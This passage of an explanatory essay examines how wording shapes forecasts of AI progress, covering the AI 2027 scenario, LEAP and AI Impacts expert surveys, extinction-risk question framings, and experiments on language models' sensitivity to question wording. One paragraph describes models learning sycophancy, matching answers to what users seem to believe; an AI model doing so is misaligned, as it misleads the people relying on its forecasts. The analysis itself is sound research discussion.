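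The authors gave no single probability for the whole scenario. They said 2027 was close to their mode, the most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at the time, and others on the team had later ones.

The most likely year in a forecast can still be quite unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and smaller chances in every later year. A title has room for only one of three facts: the most likely year is 2027, the median is 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

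A scenario's full plot is less likely to come true than its predicted date alone. If a story needs ten developments, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real scenarios contain far more than ten details, so the chance that *AI 2027* comes true as written is close to zero.

An outcome can still be likely when a detailed story of how it happens is improbable. AI could surpass human programmers by many routes, and the conjunction rule guarantees that the outcome is at least as likely as any one of them. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one route, and treats the result as the probability of the outcome, will therefore underestimate it. An enthusiast may overestimate it by judging how likely it is from how vivid the story is.

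Many readers took the title as a prediction. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025, and in January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The authors objected that such coverage misrepresented both their earlier and later views. During 2026 they moved their dates earlier again.

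Their newer forecasts are less likely to be misread this way. They use a statistical model to produce a range of dates for defined milestones, such as the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A reader can disagree with the date without having to accept or reject a story.

No experiment appears to have measured how *AI 2027* affects its readers' forecasts. Carroll's results suggest that reading it would raise the probability people give to its outcome, and Koehler's review suggests that an equally detailed story of slow progress would undo some of the effect. But *AI 2027* also came with long research supplements, and a reader who changed their mind because of those would be responding to evidence.

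### Forecasts conditional on a scenario

A researcher can use a scenario without asking anyone to believe it. A conditional forecast gives the probability or size of an outcome assuming the scenario happens, and the forecaster states the scenario's probability separately. Giving two estimates also guards against the error in Istanbul. A forecaster who gave a Soviet invasion a 1% chance, and a break in relations a 40% chance if the invasion happened, would see that the chance of both is 0.4% and that a break for any reason must be at least that likely.

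METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a small scale, asking 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict the acceleration of AI research and its social effects under several hypothetical conditions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest example so far, for which the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, using LEAP's three scenarios. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, forecast the economy under each one, and made an unconditional forecast that took every possibility into account.

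| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual US growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The economists' answers are consistent with each other. Weighting each scenario's growth rate by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their median unconditional forecast. The match is only approximate evidence, since it mixes averages with medians.

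In this calculation, even a large shift in the scenario probabilities changes expected growth only slightly. Raising "rapid" from 14% to 36%, and lowering "slow" by the same amount, would raise expected growth from 2.5% to about 2.8%. The wording of the scenario question therefore matters less to someone interested in growth over these five years than to someone who wants to know how fast AI will advance.

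Some individual answers were inconsistent. An unconditional forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones, just as an average lies between the numbers that go into it. Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to review answers that broke this rule, then excluded any that still broke it. For growth to 2030, they kept 113 of the 121 economists and AI experts. Members of the public could not revise their answers, and only 295 of 401 were kept. A looser check compared the unconditional forecast with the weighted average of the conditional ones, but by its stated formula it flagged an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the unconditional forecast. With a forecast of 2.5%, the weighted average would have had to exceed 15% or fall below −10%.

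The survey improved on LEAP's wording. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be the expert panel's most common choice, the second of titotal's three questions, and told respondents to consider both the state of AI and possible disagreement among the experts. The answers are at least probabilities, though they still reflect respondents' uncertainty about the panel.

But the form also showed respondents LEAP's earlier results: on average, experts had expected 29.8% of panelists to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate" and 22.3% "rapid". These figures were shares of panelists, while the question asked for probabilities. The economists' average for "moderate" was 47.4%, almost identical to the 47.9% on the form. Their averages for the other two scenarios differed from the form's figures by eight or nine points, so they didn't simply copy what they saw, and the match on "moderate" could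 be a coincidence.

The scenario probabilities were less stable between surveys than the growth forecasts conditional on them. When LEAP ran a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the "rapid" scenario a 20% probability, twice the 10% in the original study. The median growth forecast under that scenario was 3.0%, compared with 3.3%. Karger and colleagues suggest that the timing and the mix of respondents may explain the difference in probabilities.

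Detailed scenarios depend on respondents imagining the same thing. Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it will become. Disagreement about growth within a scenario made up 16% of the total variation in the economists' forecasts to 2030, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario would happen. But each scenario combines software, research, art and robotics, so two economists who both assume the "rapid" scenario may imagine different AI capabilities, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Their written explanations suggest that this was limited, since those who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

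Reading the scenarios may also have changed the unconditional forecasts. The economists' 2.5% forecast was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. Perhaps economists who study AI and technology expect more from AI than other forecasters do, or perhaps anyone would raise a growth forecast after reading several pages about what AI might soon accomplish. The survey's charts of past growth may have had the opposite effect, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents relied on them too heavily. The survey can't separate these effects, because every respondent saw both the scenarios and the charts.

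## Surveys of when advanced AI will arrive

Unlike LEAP's scenario question, which asks what AI will be able to do by a given date, surveys of AI timelines usually ask when AI will reach a given ability. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It also provides the best evidence on how framing affects the forecast dates, because it randomly assigns researchers different versions of the same question.

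### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents, up from 352 in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people interested in AI's future would not be more likely to reply. About 15% of those they reached took part.

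The survey has two definitions of AI that surpasses people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

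| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates record past opinion, and even the latest row shows what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition, and its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

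### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gave three answers about a milestone rather than one of the dates in the table. Half estimated how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). For HLMI, the longest period in the fixed-years version is 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier edition that Grace's team kept so that results would stay comparable.

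The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at 0%, climbs toward 100%, and has two adjustable numbers that control its shape. Finally they averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the chance, on the first person's curve, that the milestone is reached within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The published date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

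Each step adds something that respondents didn't say. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the method treats everyone as believing that the milestone will happen eventually. When people typed "never" in the fixed-probabilities version, the researchers replaced it with 100 million years. The 2116 date for FAOL also depends on extrapolation, because it is 93 years after the survey and half the respondents were asked only about dates no more than 50 years away.

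Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. If three researchers give a milestone a 0%, 5% and 95% chance by 2050, the average is 33%, which isn't close to any of their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this kind of split in the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL): for 2080 and 2100, one large group of fitted curves was near 0% and another was near 100%.

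Adamczewski also found that a gamma curve often misses one of a person's three answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly. The wording of the question affects the result far more.

### Every task or every occupation

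If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or very soon after it. But in the 2023 survey the FAOL date was 69 years later than the HLMI date, and the gap was more than 60 years in both earlier editions. The researchers assigned people to the questions at random, so a gap this large has to come from the questions and not from who answered them.

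Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several differences that might matter. For example, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps respondents expect a war or some other catastrophe to delay progress, and only the FAOL answers include that delay.

The answers themselves make this hard to believe as the main cause. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years on average, and FAOL 12.3%. Suppose one person held both views and thought the two milestones were equivalent. The chance of FAOL must be at least the chance of undisturbed science multiplied by the chance of HLMI if science is undisturbed:

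0.123 ≥ P(no disruption) × 0.347

The chance of no disruption can then be at most 35%, so this person would have to see at least a 65% chance of a major disruption of science within 20 years. Few AI researchers are likely to hold that view.

The two groups also answered different questions just beforehand. The FAOL group forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. A single exception is enough to prevent full automation, and these respondents had just thought of one. The HLMI group had instead considered four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. If people used these examples to decide what "every task" or "every occupation" meant, the HLMI group had easier examples in mind.

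Respondents may also have read the key words differently, counting physical work as part of an "occupation" but thinking of a "task" as something done on a computer. The occupations they named as the last to be automated don't fit this explanation well. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care came third, and management and the arts were also in the top five. Manual trades such as plumbing, which someone thinking of physical work would probably name, were not.

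A "task" could also suggest something short and well specified, while many jobs include vague, unwritten responsibilities. On that reading, HLMI is a lower bar than its definition implies, and the later FAOL date is closer to what people usually mean by AGI.

Finally, "full automation of labor" sounds like an economic event, so respondents may have forecast when machines will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists reviewing such surveys misread the question this way, busy respondents could easily do so too.

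Even then, they would be forecasting a gap of about 70 years between machines that do everything better and more cheaply and the general use of those machines. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether researchers really expect the world to leave such AI unused for generations, even long after AI has become better than people at AI research. He suspects that they chose not to think about it very hard. That seems to explain at least part of the gap, because a carefully considered forecast would have to account for those 70 years, and none of the explanations above does so comfortably.

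The HLMI answers also contain a smaller inconsistency. One of the 39 tasks was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the combined forecast, the 50% date for this task was 27 years away, three years later than the date for HLMI, which covers every task. By the conjunction rule, a whole list can't be finished before one of its items. A respondent could resolve this by arguing that a problem no human can solve isn't a task at which machines have to beat human workers. But most people who forecast HLMI never saw the mathematics question, and may not have thought of anything so hard.

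### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The two answer formats produce the survey's other large framing effect. Adamczewski reports the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL)? | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

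The fixed-probabilities version of the question asked researchers how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 20. The fixed-years version asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. The median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% date 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years version. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

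The effect also appears with nearer, more clearly defined milestones. In the fixed-years version, the median answer was a 50% chance that the work of retail salespeople could be fully automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or later.

Part of the reason may be that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% presupposes that it will get there, as "when" questions do. A doubter can type "never", but only by rejecting the form of the question. But this should mainly affect the 90% answers, and the gap is already there at the start of the curve. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities group's first two answers gives HLMI a chance of about 23% within 10 years, compared with the 10% that the other group stated.

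Partition dependence doesn't explain the difference either. It pulls the probability of a Yes/No event toward 50%, so it should have raised the fixed-years group's low probabilities, but those were lower than the other group's.

A simpler possibility is that people give a smallish round number whether the question asks for years or a percentage. A small number of years implies an early date, while a small percentage implies a late one. This would fit the slider experiment, in which people seemed to choose a position on the line more than a quantity. But no one has tested this explanation on AI timelines, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

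### How wording changes the estimated risk of extinction

The 2023 survey also asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent who got this question saw one of three versions. In a separate question, the survey asked people to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

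| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad", one of five options | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the third version describes a narrower event than the first. Yet its median was 10%, twice the first version's 5%. The same two medians had appeared in 2022. The Istanbul forecasters likewise rated a break in relations more likely when the question supplied a cause.

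The doubling of the median overstates the difference between the two versions. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The means differ by about three percentage points. But 1,321 people answered one version and 661 the other, which makes that difference 2.7 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

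The 9% mean in the last row is the lowest, even though "extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction and the question took HLMI for granted, both of which should have raised the answer. Partition dependence could explain this, because the form had five options instead of the two implied by a Yes/No question. In the weighted-average formula, the means of 16.2% and 9.0% give a weight on equal shares of (16.2 − 9.0)/(50 − 20) = 0.24 and an underlying belief of about 5.5%. This is only a rough illustration, because it treats "extremely bad" and extinction as the same event, but it shows that a moderate pull toward equal shares is enough to produce the difference.

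All four questions asked for percentages, so we can't tell from them whether researchers would give lower estimates if asked for "1 in X", as the public did. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect is possible but doubt it would be as extreme, partly because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers.

### Publishing a range instead of a date

Someone who wants a single figure from the 2023 survey can choose 2047, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or 2116, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), and most choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

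His remedy is to treat the HLMI and FAOL questions as one, giving their answers equal weight. He also took the median of people's curves instead of the mean. The combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He advises against quoting the middle date alone. The shortest summary he recommends is that experts think full automation will probably become possible between 2048 and 2103.

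Even that range doesn't show how widely the experts disagree, so his longer version adds the spread of their answers. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 at between 25% and 100%.

Publishing a range is good advice, because it makes selective quotation harder. It is less clear that the questions should be pooled, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that they should be. If many respondents took FAOL to mean the actual replacement of workers, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and 2073 is a compromise that few people may have believed. Adamczewski replies that earlier analyses already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to combining framings should also object to the 2047 date. That is a fair point, and rejecting all pooling would leave four separate curves.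 Adamczewski mentions in a footnote the more radical conclusion that answers so sensitive to framing may mean expert opinion on the date is unstable or undefined.

The choice between mean and median is also a matter of judgment. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He used it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines people's probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability.

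### LEAP's dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available AI system that can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In each mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

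The institute split the forecast into two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, 2047.

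Splitting the question lets people express doubt about whether the event will happen at all, which a plain "when" question does not. But it also makes the result easy to misquote. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on it this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.80 puts that doubt back:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
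|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, the date is:

2050 + 15 × (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 2057.5

The unconditional 50% date is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the date a headline would probably use. This is an illustration rather than a survey result, because it combines the medians of separate answers, and the person who gave the median probability need not be the person who gave the median date. People who are more confident that AGI will come probably also expect it sooner.

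The size of the correction depends on the first answer. With the same conditional dates, someone who gave a 95% chance of agreement before 2100 would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2052. For someone who gave 60%, the overall chance would still be only 45% in 2065. For a panelist who gave less than 50%, it would not reach 50% before 2100, as with the respondent in the earlier example who doubted that the treaty would ever collapse.

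Like LEAP's three scenarios, this question depends on the panel's agreement, but here the experts estimate the probability of a definite event. The 80% is therefore not quite their probability that AGI will exist, and the dates are for when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the system arrives.

The questions about LEAP's AGI and HLMI are too different for their dates, 2050 and 2047, to show whether experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, needs to master only 90% of the tasks, and can cost more than a human, all of which should make it arrive sooner than HLMI. But it also has to be on sale, and a majority of the panel has to accept it as AGI. The respondents differ too, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers.

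### Which wording came closer to the truth

HLMI and FAOL have not arrived, so no one can score the forecasts for them directly. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL the same chance only by 2037. If neither exists at the end of 2027, the HLMI forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the FAOL forecast a lower one, but the difference will be too small to show which wording was better.

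The survey's 39 narrower tasks are more useful for checking accuracy, because respondents expected AI to do most of them within ten years. But the published date for each task combines both answer formats, so readers can't tell which format gave more accurate forecasts.

Most other recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human up to 3.4 hours. The Mythos preview came within 20 minutes of that length before the survey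 had finished. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were, for the most part, slightly too optimistic.

Fixed-years questions produce later dates than fixed-probabilities questions, so this record suggests that the fixed-probabilities version is more accurate. The evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because milestones that AI has already reached are a biased sample. Any event that happens early makes the earlier forecast look better, and the comparison leaves out tasks that AI has not yet done.

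Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached can make the less accurate question format look better. Suppose, as an invented example, that one format gives each of ten tasks a 40% chance by the end of 2026, the other gives each a 20% chance, and AI manages two of them. On those two tasks, the first format has a Brier score of 0.36 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. On all ten, the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.16.

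A fair comparison would judge all 39 tasks on the same day, including the ones AI still can't do, and score each format's curves separately. The survey's data are public, so this is possible, but no one appears to have published such a comparison. Judges would have to decide whether a leading lab *could* have built each system within a year, because the questions were about feasibility. Tasks such as wiring a new house, which respondents expected in 17 years, would be essential because they could show where the earlier dates were too early.

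Even a clear result on the tasks would not automatically apply to HLMI or FAOL. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting AI's progress during 2025. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree by decades about how much longer it will take before machines can do every job. Recent results in programming suggest that experts' dates for software tasks were too late, but they barely help in choosing between the survey's two wordings for surgery and management.

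### What stays the same when the wording changes

The direction of a recent change is more reliable than any of the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Expected dates also moved earlier for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, by one year on average across all 32. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all the questions as identical to the earlier ones, so new wording can't explain the shift. New respondents probably don't explain it either, because in 2023 people from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 answered much like everyone else.

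The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, but the remaining waits shrank by nearly the same proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. Similarly, in the extinction survey, the public's estimates fell sharply with the new form while the ratio between the two risks hardly changed. Researchers may have had a fairly definite sense that the wait for AI was about a third shorter than they had thought, without having a definite date in mind.

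One match could be luck, however, and it did not occur between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved a year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Part of that difference may come from the curve-fitting, which has to extrapolate short answers into the distant future. As a check, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* reports that in 2016 the unprocessed median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years. In 2023 the same format produced 40, 70 and 100. All three dates moved earlier, the first by three years and the last by 93. A trend is more convincing when it appears both in the raw answers and under more than one wording. In the fitted dates, the change from 2022 to 2023 appears under both wordings.

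Comparisons between groups can also be valid when a question's wording may have biased the answers, if everyone answered the same question. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other researchers did. The format may have shifted both groups' dates, but it would have to shift them by different amounts to create the gap.

An answer that stays the same from year to year can still depend on how the question is framed. The median estimate of the chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median estimates for extinction were equally steady, at 5% for one wording and 10% for the other, so the five-point difference between the wordings also persisted.

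Answers from different years can be compared only if the question stays the same. In 2019 another team, led by Baobao Zhang, ran a follow-up and changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. *2022 AI expert survey results* says that most of those answers can't be compared with the 2016 or 2022 ones. In the discussion below it, a member of Zhang's team pointed out that people who had taken part in 2016 got exactly the same question again, so a change in their answers can't come from a change in the wording.

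## How language models respond to the wording and source of a question

People remember the first version of a question when they answer the second, so most framing experiments randomly assign them to two groups and show each group one version. A language model starts each new chat with no record of the last one, unless its operator supplies it. Researchers can therefore ask the same model both versions, thousands of times if they like, and directly measure how much the wording changes its forecast.

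### Why a model would pick up cues

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, where wording and outcomes are correlated. If reporters mostly write that a treaty may "survive" when it is in trouble, a model that predicts their articles well will have learned that connection, even if nobody intended it. Using the connection can be sound under the odds rule.

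Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to match its answers to what users already seem to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy can move a forecast in the same direction as the patterns a model has learned from reporters' writing, but a sycophantic model uses the word as evidence about the user rather than about the treaty.

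### Sensitivity, lean and accuracy

People discussing these experiments often confuse three findings. A model is sensitive to wording if rewording a question about the same event changes its answer. It has a lean if its errors are mostly in one direction, such as towards Yes. It loses accuracy if its forecasts are further from the actual outcomes.

A change in wording can shift a model's forecasts substantially without changing its Brier score. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and a model gives every event 40% under one wording and 60% under another. Each forecast moves by 20 points, from leaning No to leaning Yes, but the Brier score is 0.26 under both wordings.

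### Questions that name an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests biased phrasings on nine open models, which anyone can download. The models classify legal problems, financial queries and medical cases, or plan a robot's household chores. Almost none of the tasks are forecasts. In one case, a customer wants to bring a small-claims action against a chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is a plausible but wrong one. Some questions offered four categories, while others named one of them, as in "Is this a consumer question?"

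| Multiple-choice question | Correct answers, range across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Names the correct category | 70–90% |
| Names no category | 55–62% |
| Names a wrong category | 48–62% |

A model that always agreed with the question would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom row, so the high scores in the top row don't show better reasoning. Larger models agreed less. When only the phrasing of the question changed, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 84% if the question named the correct category and 34% if it named a wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 67% and 61%.

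Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every Yes/No version of any case correctly. This standard is hard to meet because each case had more than 54 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right in only about 6% of cases.

Adding a misleading reason did much less damage than naming a wrong category. But in the example Kim and colleagues print, the question with the misleading reason still names the correct category. The two cues conflict, so the comparison may understate the damage a misleading reason can do.

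The models also had to answer in a few words, without reasoning first. A question such as "Will the treaty collapse?" names one outcome, just as these questions name one category, so it is worth checking whether forecasts lean towards the named outcome. We can't estimate the size of any such lean from this experiment.

### Changing the instructions

The instructions that accompany a question, known as the prompt, have little effect on forecasting accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave four models 100 questions from ForecastBench. A plain prompt asked for a probability. Another 37 prompts kept the questions the same but added something, such as a request to start from the base rate, a promised tip or a warning about overconfidence.

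Thirty of the 37 additions changed the Brier score by less than 0.01, for models that scored between 0.21 and 0.23. Only two had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, the step-by-step use of the odds rule, raised the score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. The warnings about overconfidence and anchoring had no measurable effect.

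The Bayesian prompt barely changed the average forecast (48%, compared with 45% under the plain prompt), but it made forecasts more extreme. They were 20 points from 50% on average, up from 13. The loss of accuracy therefore came mostly from unjustified confidence and hardly at all from a bias toward yes or no.

A follow-up that used longer prompts and added two models trained to reason before answering found something closer to the opposite. The average forecast was 38% when the prompt asked for base rates and frequencies, and 50% when the prompt was one written by superforecasters. But the base-rate prompt did not significantly change accuracy compared with the plain prompt, and the superforecasters' prompt made it worse by 0.023.

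Changing the form of the answer can harm forecasts more. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote their forecasts as narratives. In this format, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The best models did only about as well with narratives as the previous generation did when asked directly.

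### Adding news to the question

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. Averaging the four models' results gives these shares of correct Yes/No answers:

| Topic | Question alone | With news |
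|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

The news changed many answers but didn't improve them overall, as accuracy across all topics went from 64% to 62%. Each topic had 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy on that topic by four percentage points, and the differences between topics could partly be luck. The paper also attributes differences to how the question is worded, but every forecast used the same prompt, with or without the news.

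Models sometimes abandon a correct forecast after reading headlines or search results. One model correctly answered No when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then switched to Yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another question asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic programme and answered correctly, but after its search returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it answered about the show instead and got it wrong. Spelling out the name in the question would have prevented this mistake.

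The study's Brier scores are hard to use. GPT-4.1 got 22 of 25 geopolitical questions right without news. If its stated probabilities were on the same side of 50% as its answers, each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/25 = 0.34, but the reported score is 0.40. The prompt required an answer and a "confidence". This ambiguous wording seems to have affected the scores more than the news did, because models probably gave their confidence in No where the scoring expected a probability of Yes.

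### The lean towards Yes, and what became of it

Models from 2024 leaned towards Yes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their average probabilities were 12, 7 and 14 percentage points higher, respectively, than the share of questions that resolved Yes.

This bias explains little of the models' inaccuracy. Removing a constant error from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that error, so correcting Gemini's 14-point bias would have lowered its score by about 0.02, from 0.182 to 0.162. That is still worse than the Metaculus crowd's score of 0.084.

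These models are now outdated, and newer ones don't all lean in the same direction. For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate questions. The two answers should total 100%.

| Model | Average total of the two answers |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 116.6% |
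| Llama 3.3 70B | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% |

Fourteen of the 16 models had totals above 100%, and the two Claude models in the table were the exceptions. A high total shows that a model favours whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 57% for success and 56% for failure, a total of 113%. Cho and Koshiyama call a high total optimism and a low one pessimism, but their measure can't distinguish the two. A model that gave every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing would be very optimistic, but its total would be exactly 100%.

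An excess of 10 points is about 5 points per answer. If a model's forecasts were otherwise well calibrated, a 5-point lean would add only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its Brier score. It could still matter to someone comparing two forecasts whose questions name opposite outcomes.

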